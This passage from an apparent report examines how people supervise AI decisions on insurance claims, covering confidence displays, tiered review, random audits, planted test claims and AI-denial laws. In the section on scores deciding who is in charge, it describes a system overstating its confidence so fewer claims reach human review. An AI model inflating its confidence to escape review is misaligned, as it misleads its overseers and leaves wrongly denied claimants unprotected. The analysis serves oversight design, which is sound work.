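A cruder signal could serve supervisors better than a precise one only because they use information imperfectly. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether it does with 149 American loan specialists who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each one approved or denied 50 real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers knew, and earned ten cents for every right decision. The specialists had no AI for ten applications and saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment for another ten. For the other thirty, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

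| What the specialists saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The AI's score | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% cut-off beat the raw score by 4 percentage points and working without AI by 6. It also saved about three seconds per application compared with the raw score. The other two cut-offs gave no clear gain over working without AI, so simplifying the score helped only when the cut-off was set at the right level.

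Less information helped because the specialists gave their own reading of an application too much weight. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying and gives the AI's score half the weight it deserves. In log-odds, the specialist's belief is

log(v / (1 − v)) = log(0.4 / 0.6) + 0.5 × log(c / (1 − c))

If the score *c* is 60%, *v* is 45% and the specialist denies a loan that should be approved. Suppose instead that the screen shows only "above 50%", and applications in that group average 80%. If the specialist treats the message as a score of 80%, *v* rises to 57% and the loan is approved. For an applicant with a score of 90%, *v* falls from 67% to 57%, but the loan is still approved. The message makes borderline cases more persuasive at the expense of strong cases, which can usually become less persuasive and still be approved.

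Showing an exact score and showing only whether it passes a cut-off can lead to different decisions. A specialist who gives an applicant only a 20% chance of repaying would narrowly approve at a score of 95%, where *v* is 52%, but would deny on seeing only "above 50%", where *v* is 33%. Whether a cut-off helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best single cut-off is usually close to the point where the AI, deciding alone, would switch from one action to the other. The experiment rewarded right approvals and right denials equally, so that point was 50%. In the insurance example, where a wrongful denial costs ten times as much as a wrongful payment, the switching point would be a 9% chance that the claim is valid. An adjuster would then see "above 9%" on many claims that are probably invalid, and the insurer would have to explain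 that this message supports payment.

The signal "above 50%" is true, unlike the inflated confidence that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested. But it can still mislead if the person who chooses the cut-off wants a different outcome from the person using the signal. The theory assumes that both want the same outcome, whereas an insurer that wanted more denials could move the cut-off.

The largest limit on the result is that the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. The AI had every detail in the application, and a specialist's opinion added nothing to the prediction once the AI's score was known. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, so any display that made people follow it more closely would have raised accuracy, as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments. The theory allows for people who have information the AI lacks, but the experiment did not test that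 case. In a separate experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people recruited online checked facts, and bands did no better than full scores.

The best display also varied between specialists. Those with less experience gained more from the AI, and men gained nearly four times as much as women, although both sexes did equally well without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate that giving about 45% of them a different cut-off would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. Asking specialists what they want might not achieve this gain. When given the choice, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI.

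### Confidence that changes during a case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that more detail about an aid's confidence did help pilots. A neural network advised 30 instructor pilots on detecting and handling ice on the aircraft, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence updated continually. The pilots who saw these updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely.

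The two experiments are easy to reconcile. McGuirl and Sarter compared a signal of the aid's current confidence with a single average, which can't help a pilot decide whether to believe the aid at a given moment. In the loan experiment, even the yes-or-no message was specific to each application. The pilots could also use their own sense of how the aircraft was responding, and they could change their decisions as the confidence changed.

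Most displays for insurance claims show one confidence score at the end. But a claim that develops over several weeks is more like the pilots' task, since an invoice or an engineer's report can make a confident denial doubtful. An adjuster who sees the score fall after the report arrives has a reason to reopen the decision, which a single score of 80% would not give.

### Withholding an answer or waiting for a veto

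An AI that withholds its doubtful answers returns those cases to the person without a suggestion. This can help when people fear blame for overruling a machine. In a model by McLaughlin and Spiess, which Dreyfuss and Hoong describe, people face an extra penalty when they wrongly depart from the AI's recommendation. They therefore follow weak recommendations too often, and removing the recommendation in uncertain cases can improve their decisions. An adjuster who has to justify every disagreement to a manager faces a similar penalty. Without a recommendation, the adjuster can still see the relevant evidence, such as the policy's exclusion for wear and the photographs of the roof.

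With a veto, by contrast, silence counts as consent. If the adjuster is ill or has 60 claims to review by five o'clock, the system's decision stands even though nobody has agreed to it. The danger depends on the system's default action. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, give an example in which an AI sends a human resources team a question about parental leave, with a deadline. If nobody answers, the system treats the matter as needing individual consideration instead of assuming a yes or a no. On the same principle, an insurer could let an unanswered payment go ahead but hold an unanswered denial until a person reviews it.

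### Three tiers in practice

Many workflows combine these designs by sorting cases into three tiers. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026, *When to Trust the Map*) built one for car security, where an AI matches reports of software flaws to a catalogue of attackers' methods. The workflow accepts the most confident matches automatically, sends the middle group to an analyst and holds the least confident until more evidence arrives. The confidence score combines agreement across repeated runs with a second check of each match against the text of the report. The researchers tested the workflow on 185 matches, keeping the cut-off for holding at 10% and trying three cut-offs for automatic acceptance.

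| Cut-off for automatic acceptance | Automatic | Review | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 49, of which 43 right | 129, of which 30 right | 7, none right |
| 38% | 83, of which 60 right | 95, of which 13 right | 7, none right |
| 21% | 125, of which 67 right | 53, of which 6 right | 7, none right |

At the strictest setting, 88% of the automatic matches were right, but analysts would still have to review 70% of all matches. Heo and colleagues did not test how well analysts handle that middle group, and say this question needs a field study.

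A hold would suit a roof claim that lacks an engineer's report, provided the system also requests the report. But the claimant goes unpaid while the claim is held. An insurer that held every claim it couldn't confidently deny would be refusing people without sending a denial, so each held claim needs a date on which a person takes it over.

Shahid and colleagues propose CHAP, an open standard for recording how people and AI agents share work. Its example review rule also has three tiers. A person fully reviews outputs with confidence below 70% and spot-checks those between 70% and 85%. Outputs above 85% go ahead, with at most a sample reviewed. On the claims desk, the answers marked 60%, 80% and 95% would fall into the first, second and third tiers. The thresholds are only illustrative, and they would be far too lenient for denials if a quarter of those marked 95% are wrong, as in the earlier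 example.

The rule tests how critical a task is before it tests confidence, and a person fully reviews any highly critical task whatever the score. Shahid and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined British motor claim, in which the caller mentions having been on the way to their mother's funeral when the collision happened. The AI that takes the call flags a recent bereavement, which sends the claim to a senior handler within four hours, however small the claim is. The handler corrects the settlement, because the AI had misclassified some earlier damage, and applies the insurer's policy for vulnerable customers.

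A confidence score could not have replaced this override, because a system can report 99% confidence in the right settlement and still have no information about whether a grieving customer needs more time or a different kind of conversation. But the override works only if the system detects the mention of the funeral. Otherwise, the ordinary rule applies, and a high score could send the claim through without anyone reading it. An insurer therefore has to test how often the system misses such remarks, as well as how often it gets settlements wrong.

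### Authority that depends on a track record

An organisation can also loosen its control as a system builds a record, rather than deciding case by case. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that about 10% get a random safety check after that. This moves the AI from level 5 to about level 8 on the ten-level scale.

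Fortune (2026) reported that doctors have warned the scheme puts patients at risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months but states that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

A record of this length gives only limited assurance. By Lonkar's formula for error-free tests, even 250 renewals without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, assuming the physicians would have caught any errors.

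The Doctronic pilot keeps a separate count for each class of drug, which helps prevent a system from gaining autonomy through easy cases and then applying it to hard ones. An insurer would need a similar rule, since 250 correct payments are little evidence that a system can be trusted to deny claims. The timing of the review matters too. A physician who objects to a renewal a week later can usually still change the prescription, but a family whose roof claim the system wrongly denied may already have had a week of rain leaking into their home.

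Shahid and colleagues describe giving an AI system more authority in stages, based partly on its results. In shadow mode, the organisation records the AI's output but doesn't use it. In trial mode, a person reviews all of the output, and in production the organisation's policy sets the amount of review. In their example, the AI can move up a stage only after a minimum number of tasks, with no critical incidents or policy breaches and low enough rates of rejection and override. People in specified roles must then approve the move.

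The override rate is the weak point in this list because it falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop reading. Adjusters who approve everything in four minutes would give the system an excellent record, which would help exempt it from review altogether. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can be rushed or inconsistent, and that their protocol can't detect someone who approves an output without reading it. An insurer could check for this by adding claims with known errors to the queue and counting how many its adjusters catch.

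A system's track record and its confidence score each compensate for a weakness in the other. The track record doesn't show which of today's claims are unusual, and the confidence score may be badly calibrated. An insurer could use the track record to set the most authority a system may have for each type of claim, then reduce that authority in a particular case if the system's confidence is low.

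### When the score decides who is in charge

When a score determines who decides a case, some of the people involved have a reason to change the score. The vendor may have promised the insurer a certain share of automatic decisions, and the insurer wants to pay fewer reviewers. Overworked adjusters may welcome a shorter queue. The claimant has the most to lose when no person reviews the claim, and is the least likely to know that this has happened.

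The simplest method is to move the cut-off. When Heo and colleagues lowered theirs from 74% to 21%, 76 matches left the review tier, and 52 of them were wrong. They were openly testing each setting's effect, but a manager under pressure to cut costs could make the same change without retraining anything.

Inflating the confidence itself is harder to spot. Suppose the claims desk reviews everything below 85%, and a new version of its system gives the same 1,000 recommendations but states 95% wherever it used to state 80%. Adjusters now review 100 claims instead of 400. The number of wrong recommendations that go through unreviewed rises from 60 to 114, although the cut-off and the system's overall accuracy have not changed. A developer who rewards a system for finishing claims without human help may unintentionally teach it to state high confidence.

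Some proposed safeguards make such changes visible. Under CHAP, the organisation can store each routing decision with its score, the rule applied and the reason for the outcome. New entries go at the end of a log, each linked to the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor could then see that reviews fell by three-quarters in the week the new version arrived. But the log holds the score the system stated, so an inflated 95% looks the same as an accurate one. To tell them apart, the insurer has to repeat the calibration test on fresh claims, where answers with the inflated score would be right only 82% of the time.

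Other safeguards limit what a high score can do. Heo and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of supporting evidence before the system may act, because their combined score could be high even when the evidence was weak. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, go further and never let the AI act alone, however confident it is. Their system recommends whether to insure a business, but its output has no field that could carry out the decision. Highly uncertain cases go straight to an underwriter, who must approve every decision. Inflating the score would therefore not avoid review, though it might make the review less careful.

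Roy and Singh also have a second AI challenge the first one's draft. In 500 test cases, this raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and cut the number of risky businesses that the system wrongly recommended insuring from 18 to 5. Such a challenge gives the underwriter specific objections to examine, which a percentage doesn't. But the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both wrote the draft and challenged it, and Heo and colleagues also used one model to propose matches and check them. Two copies of a model may share the flaw that caused the error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

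Defenders of routing cases by confidence can answer that sending every case to a person also creates bad incentives, because overloaded reviewers learn to click "approve", and that a score can at least be tested. This defence is reasonable for payments, where the insurer bears most of the cost of a mistake and so has its own reason to keep the score accurate. It is much weaker for denials, where an inflated score saves the insurer money at the claimant's expense. For denials, the people who set the cut-offs and test the calibration should not be those whose budget improves when fewer claims go to review.

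## What supervisors can learn when outcomes are late or missing

Supervisors can learn how far to trust a system's stated confidence only if they find out which answers were right. In the experiments on learning, participants found out within seconds. After denying a roof claim, an insurance adjuster may hear about it again only if the owner appeals, perhaps months later. The adjuster will probably never hear about a claim that was wrongly paid. The outcomes adjusters hear about are therefore a skewed sample of all decisions, so experience can mislead even an adjuster who learns from it sensibly.

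### What makes a claim decision right

A decision is right if it gives the claimant what the policy promises on the true facts, but an insurer has to rely on something it can observe, such as the judgement of experts, the result of an appeal or a court ruling. These can disagree about the same roof leak. Two senior adjusters might read the file and agree that wear caused the leak. The owner might then appeal with weather records that neither adjuster had seen, and win. In another case, a court might decide years later that the policy's exclusion for wear was too vague to apply.

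The system's denial counts as an error if the insurer wants to know how often it wrongs claimants, because the policy covered the roof. To measure how well the system reads a file, the insurer should also note that the weather records arrived later and weren't in the original file. If the insurer mixes the two kinds of result, its calibration figure will be hard to interpret.

Expert judgement is usually the quickest standard to apply, but experts don't always agree. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians independently scored the information that a language model had extracted from artificial medical claim files. The scores were high, at least 4 out of 5 in every category, but the clinicians agreed only moderately.

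*InsClaimBench* avoids much of this uncertainty by using constructed claims with known answers. Claims experts and language models broke insurance policies and law into yes-or-no questions, and the experts defined how the answers combine into a decision and an amount. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote 3,780 motor, property and health claim files, with evidence that determined the answer to each question. Four experts who checked a sample got about 97% of the payment decisions right, but two experts working on the same claims gave the same answer to only about 91% of the yes-or-no questions.

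The six models tested got between 74% and 80% of the payment decisions right.

| | Right decision | Right decision and amount | Every rule right | Right decision, at least one rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.2% | 64.3% | 14.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 69.7% | 36.9% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 73.2% | 32.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.5% | 69.2% | 26.5% | 54.6% |
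| Qwen3.8 Flash | 76.6% | 64.9% | 26.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.2% | 47.5% | 15.0% | 61.9% |

The last column matters most for a supervisor who learns from outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of the rules correctly, but a claim has about 23 of them, so it usually got at least one wrong. In 60% of the claims it decided correctly, it had misjudged at least one rule. A payment decision can still be right despite such a mistake because a claim often fails or succeeds for several reasons. If the policy had lapsed before the storm, denial is right even if the system misjudged the cause of the leak. An adjuster who sees that the denial was right will trust the system more, although the same mistake could make its decision on the next claim wrong.

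All six models were weakest at working out what had happened and what caused the loss, which is the question in the roof claim. They got this right 70% to 76% of the time, compared with about 98% for the experts. When GPT-5.6 Sol got this wrong, its payment decision was still right 58% of the time.

The researchers also altered selected facts in each claim and asked the models again. Where a change should have reversed a model's correct judgement about eligibility, causation or coverage, the new judgement was wrong 29% to 40% of the time. An engineer's report can change a real claim in the same way, so a supervisor can't assume that a system that read the first file correctly will do the same with the updated one.

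These results do not prove that the models reached the right payments through wrong reasoning. The researchers asked about each rule and about the payment in separate requests, so a model may not have relied on its mistaken answer about a rule when deciding whether to pay. The claim files are also tidier than real ones, which may have missing or conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped write the test it took, but this seems to have mattered little. When a DeepSeek model wrote the claims instead, no model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.1 percentage points.

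### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals provide outcomes on real claims, but claimants choose which denials to appeal. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, has collected appeal figures for several kinds of health insurance. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment already received, under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) cover requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the federal programme for older and disabled people, and Medicaid is for people with low incomes.

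| | Denials appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, claims after treatment, 2024 | under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment, 2025 | not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, requests before treatment, 2025 | not published | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov, requests before treatment, 2025 | not published | 43% |

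The two Medicare Advantage rows do not show a trend, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests.

The 80.7% covers only denials that people appealed, and those who didn't appeal may have had much weaker cases. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and 80.7% of those were overturned, so 9.3% of all denials were overturned. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every denial nobody appealed was right, to 97.8%, if every one of them was wrong. For HealthCare.gov claims, where people appealed only about 0.3% of denials, the range is about 0.1% to 99.8%.

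An invented example shows how much the overturn rate can differ from the error rate. An insurer denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the 100 people with valid claims appeal, and so do 18 of the other 900. If the appeals are decided correctly, 30 of 48 succeed, an overturn rate of 62.5%, although only 10% of the denials were wrong. The insurer never hears from the other 70 people it wrongly denied.

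People who appeal may differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the strength of their claims. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. HealthCare.gov customers took at least 5,881 denials to an outside reviewer in 2024, about one for every 14,000 that insurers issued. A supervisor who learned only from outside reviewers' rulings would wait a long time for feedback.

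An overturned denial is also ambiguous evidence about the system. KFF notes that a high overturn rate could mean that insurers should have approved the requests at first, or that the first requests lacked documents. Overturn rates may also depend on appeal procedures. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may give the plan a reason to consider the appeal more carefully. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no such automatic step. Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40%, but it isn't possible to tell from these rates which insurer made better initial decisions.

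Appeals reveal almost no wrongful payments, because people seldom contest a decision to pay them. They can also distort what individual adjusters learn. If the insurer tells adjusters only about reversed denials, every outcome they see is an error. In Li and Steyvers' learning model, the adjusters' trust in confident denials would then keep falling even if nearly all of those denials were right.

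### The errors that nobody reviews

The insurer's own review rule creates a second bias. Suppose the claims desk reviews every answer with confidence below 95% and accepts the rest unchecked. Its adjusters see only the 300 answers marked 80% and the 100 marked 60%. Of those 400 answers, 310 are right, so the system looks 77.5% accurate to them, although its true accuracy is 85%. They find 90 wrong answers and never see the other 60, all given with 95% confidence.

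The system's confidence determines which cases get a label, or known outcome, so the adjusters have no evidence about the answers that the insurer trusts most. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The adjusters might try to estimate the missing accuracy from the claims they do see, but the result would be falsely reassuring. Answers marked 60% are right 64% of the time and answers marked 80% are right 82% of the time, so the system looks slightly underconfident. A straight line through those two points, on the log-odds scale used for the calibration test, predicts that answers marked 95% are right 95.3% of the time, but the real figure is 90%. Even if the adjusters examined every reviewed claim perfectly, they could still conclude that the confident answers needed no review.

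Appeals would correct this only a little. In the earlier example, the 60 confident errors were 25 wrongful denials and 35 wrongful payments. If one in ten of the wrongly denied claimants appealed, the desk would learn of two or three of the 60 errors.

A denial can also keep evidence from being collected. The insurer may not send an engineer to inspect a roof it has already decided not to pay for, and once the owner has replaced the shingles, nobody can establish whether wear or hail damaged the old ones. Records of past denials then contain the system's answer but no independent outcome to compare with it.

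### What adjusters report

Selective review may help explain why claims adjusters are so critical of AI. Claims Journal (2026) reported an analysis by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Between June 2025 and May 2026, 98% of claims adjusters' comments about AI were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. One Glassdoor reviewer said they often spent 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI-generated mistakes, and another had come to doubt the accuracy of some claims work.

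Taylor (2026) interviewed people in the insurance trade for the WIRED article *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*. Ahmad Jackson worked for a large insurer that had introduced AI to take the first report of each loss. The AI was supposed to settle simple claims quickly and pass complicated ones to people, but Jackson received a surge of misclassified claims and found invented details in the summaries. When he unknowingly repeated those details to claimants or their lawyers, they blamed him. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster and now a consultant, said that a smudge on a lawyer's document can lead the AI to invent something, which can result in a wrong payment.

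People choose whether to post a review and whether to mention AI in it, so the 98% does not measure what adjusters in general think. It also does not measure how often the systems are wrong. Adjusters have reasons to dislike AI that have little to do with its accuracy. According to Claims Journal, advertised adjuster jobs had fallen 55% from their post-pandemic peak, compared with 36% for other jobs. Glassdoor's economist told Taylor that reviews become more hostile to AI when workers sense that layoffs are coming. Carrier Management (2026) lists pressure to use the tools and worse work as further causes. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes a separate analysis of Glassdoor reviews, in which employees were most negative where leaders' ambitions for AI exceeded what the company had put in place.

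But even accurate reports from adjusters would tend to make the systems look worse than they are, because adjusters get the claims that automation could not finish. Lemonade, an insurer built around automation, told Taylor that it handled about 55% of its claims automatically. Its staff mostly see the rest. On the claims desk, the same effect lowers the apparent accuracy from 85% to 77.5%.

The complaints are still useful evidence about particular faults. Jackson could tell that a summary contained something false by comparing it with the file, without an appeal or a court ruling. An insurer that recorded each such correction alongside the system's stated confidence would get outcomes within days that it might otherwise never collect.

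### Rare errors

Suppose the insurer does ask adjusters to check some confident answers. If an adjuster checks ten a week and 2% of them are wrong, the adjuster will find an error about once every five weeks. If the error rate doubles, that becomes once every two and a half weeks, a change that is hard to notice.

After ten weeks at the doubled rate, the adjuster would have seen four errors on average instead of two. But there is a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer, and even at the old rate there was a 14% chance of seeing four or more. A more careful adjuster might raise the alarm only at an error count that the old rate would reach less than one time in 20. With 400 checks, that count is 14, and the doubled rate would reach it only about 73% of the time. At ten checks a week, 400 checks would take one adjuster 40 weeks, or twenty adjusters two weeks if they pooled their results.

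This calculation assumes that the adjuster catches every error. An adjuster who catches half would find one about every ten weeks at the old rate. If the error rate doubled while the share of errors the adjuster caught halved, the number found would not change.

### When checking fails

People can check an answer, feel sure of it and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had one that the tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

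Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.

One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would miss the fault, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. A similar problem can arise with the roof claim. An adjuster could confirm the address, the policy dates and the contractor's name without learning whether a storm or wear caused the leak.

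Seeing an obvious failure made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with a visible error, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success can restore a false sense of safety.

A clearer account of the system's work doesn't necessarily help supervisors spot wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They correctly judged only 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of those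 steps, compared with 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays.

The third study tested an interface built around that list, with links to the evidence for each item, against the ordinary record of the agent's actions. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. But overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study. When people accepted a bad answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the interface's green ticks may have contributed, since one appeared beside every requirement the agent assessed as met. An insurer that displayed "cause of loss: verified" beside a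 denial could have the same problem.

Supervisors can also check less carefully as requests repeat. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

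Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in a low result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an adjuster who must answer for a denial. People who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. But even early in the session, five out of six people approved a command they should have stopped.

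Users don't necessarily stop supervising as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on data that Anthropic released in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible use of attention, but it misses errors that don't look wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing the hidden errors than people who seldom did, though better programmers fixed more of them.

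The same pattern in claims work would favour keeping experienced adjusters as reviewers. It would also create a problem later, because people learn to judge claims without help by working in entry-level adjuster jobs, and postings for those jobs have fallen by nearly 50% since early 2024, according to Claims Journal.

### Random audits

The direct remedy for selective labels is to review some confident answers chosen at random. Suppose the desk audits 60 of its 600 claims marked 95% and finds that 54 are right. Each audited claim stands for ten, so the desk can combine them with the 310 right answers among the claims it reviews anyway:

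estimated accuracy = (310 + 10 × 54) / 1,000 = 85%

This recovers the system's true accuracy, whereas the reviewed claims alone gave an estimate of 77.5%. In general, the desk divides each result by that claim's chance of being picked. The method fails if any kind of claim has no chance of being picked, or if managers choose the audits themselves, since they may pick claims that are easy to check.

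Sixty audits are not quite enough to show that the system is overconfident at 95%, because the Wilson interval for 54 correct out of 60 runs from 79.9% to 95.3%. At the same accuracy, 80 audits would be just enough, as in the calibration test. But only about 13 of them would be denials if the desk picked at random from all 600 claims. It could instead audit 40 of the 100 denials and 40 of the 500 payments. If 30 of the 40 denials were right, the interval for denials would be about 60% to 86%, and the desk would know that it should not issue them without review. To estimate overall accuracy, it would count each audited denial as 2.5 claims and each audited payment as 12.5.

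As in a calibration test, auditors should decide each claim before they see the system's answer. If they audit a denial before the letter goes out, they can spare the claimant harm that they could only measure a month later.

Audits cost money, and most audited claims will turn out to be right. At an error rate of 2%, an insurer pays for 50 reviews, on average, to find one error. But the audits also give it the evidence to leave other claims unchecked. In Deng's fraud data, a moderate amount of random checking reduced the analysts' total work for this reason, though too much increased it.

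### Planted claims and personal feedback

Random audits measure the system, but an insurer can also measure its reviewers by planting claims with known errors among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Based on *InsClaimBench*'s method, the insurer could take a settled claim, change one fact so that the right decision reverses, and attach the old recommendation. It must mark these claims in its records so that no letter or payment results from them.

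Planted claims also give adjusters practice at finding errors. An adjuster who checks ten confident answers a week and receives one planted claim will see about 1.2 errors a week instead of 0.2. But this would distort the adjuster's view of the system, because nearly 11% of the confident answers they see would be wrong instead of 2%. The insurer can avoid this by revealing each planted claim right after the adjuster decides it and leaving it out of the system's published record.

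The results depend heavily on which errors the insurer plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed one hidden error 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. An insurer that planted only obvious errors, such as a wrong date, would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. One planted claim a week is also too few to measure any one person's performance precisely. An adjuster who catches six of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, so the figures are better for judging the desk's working conditions than for ranking its staff.

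Telling reviewers about their own results may improve their checking. Participants in the programming study saw how their first three solutions had turned out before they started the next three. They then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They did about as many extra checks as before, but more of the checks could expose the error, and they more often understood what they saw. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

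Their confidence on tasks with hidden errors hardly changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 before the feedback and 4.09 after it. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed an error, provided the researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden error and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. An insurer deciding which reviews to repeat might therefore learn more by asking adjusters whether they checked a claim less thoroughly than usual, instead of asking whether they are sure.

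The feedback should cover the recommendations an adjuster accepted as well as those they overruled. Otherwise, an adjuster who accepts every recommendation will have no recorded mistakes.

### After a model update

When the insurer installs a new version of the system, adjusters' experience of the old one can become a liability. Suppose an adjuster has seen 200 outcomes at 95% confidence, 196 of them right, and so believes that such answers are right 98% of the time. The new version is right only 90% of the time. After 50 more outcomes, 45 of them right, an adjuster who treats all 250 as equally relevant will believe

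(196 + 45) / 250 = 96.4%

If the insurer had announced the change, the adjuster could have treated the old record as a rough guide worth only ten cases. The belief would then be

(9.8 + 45) / 60 = 91.3%

which is close to the truth. At ten outcomes a week, the first adjuster will have spent five weeks relying on a system that makes five times as many mistakes as the old one, and will hardly have noticed.

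An improvement causes the opposite problem. Adjusters who learned to distrust the old version's theft recommendations may keep rejecting the new version's after the fault is fixed, and they will not discover the fix if the insurer never tells them which rejected recommendations were right.

Telling adjusters only that the system has changed could make them doubt its answers as well as its confidence, as the warning did in the city-photo experiment. They also need the new version's accuracy at each confidence level, separately for payments and denials, and examples of claims that the two versions decide differently. Until the desk has those figures, it has no basis for letting decisions the new version makes with 95% confidence skip review just because the old version's did.

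## What the law requires of the person who decides a claim

As of December 2026, more than a dozen American states restrict how health insurers use AI to deny treatment. Many let software approve treatment but require a clinician to make any denial on medical grounds, however confident the system is. Similar rules for home and car claims are mostly still proposals. In the EU, data-protection law is the main limit on automatic denials. Requiring a person to approve denials works only if that person stops the wrong ones. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth and Cigna allege that this safeguard failed, but at last report they had not proved it in either case.

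### Denials that only a clinician may make

California enacted SB 1120 in September 2024. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

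The law restricts who may deny or modify a request but not who may approve one, so an insurer can let software approve treatment at any confidence level it chooses. The word "delay" could also affect the three-tier workflows described earlier, because holding doubtful requests might break the law if it postponed care. Insurers normally have five business days to decide once they have the necessary information, or 72 hours in urgent cases. An insurer that can't decide in time must tell the patient and the provider what is missing and when to expect a decision.

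The law applies before a claim is denied because so few people challenge a denial afterwards. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, cited figures showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025).

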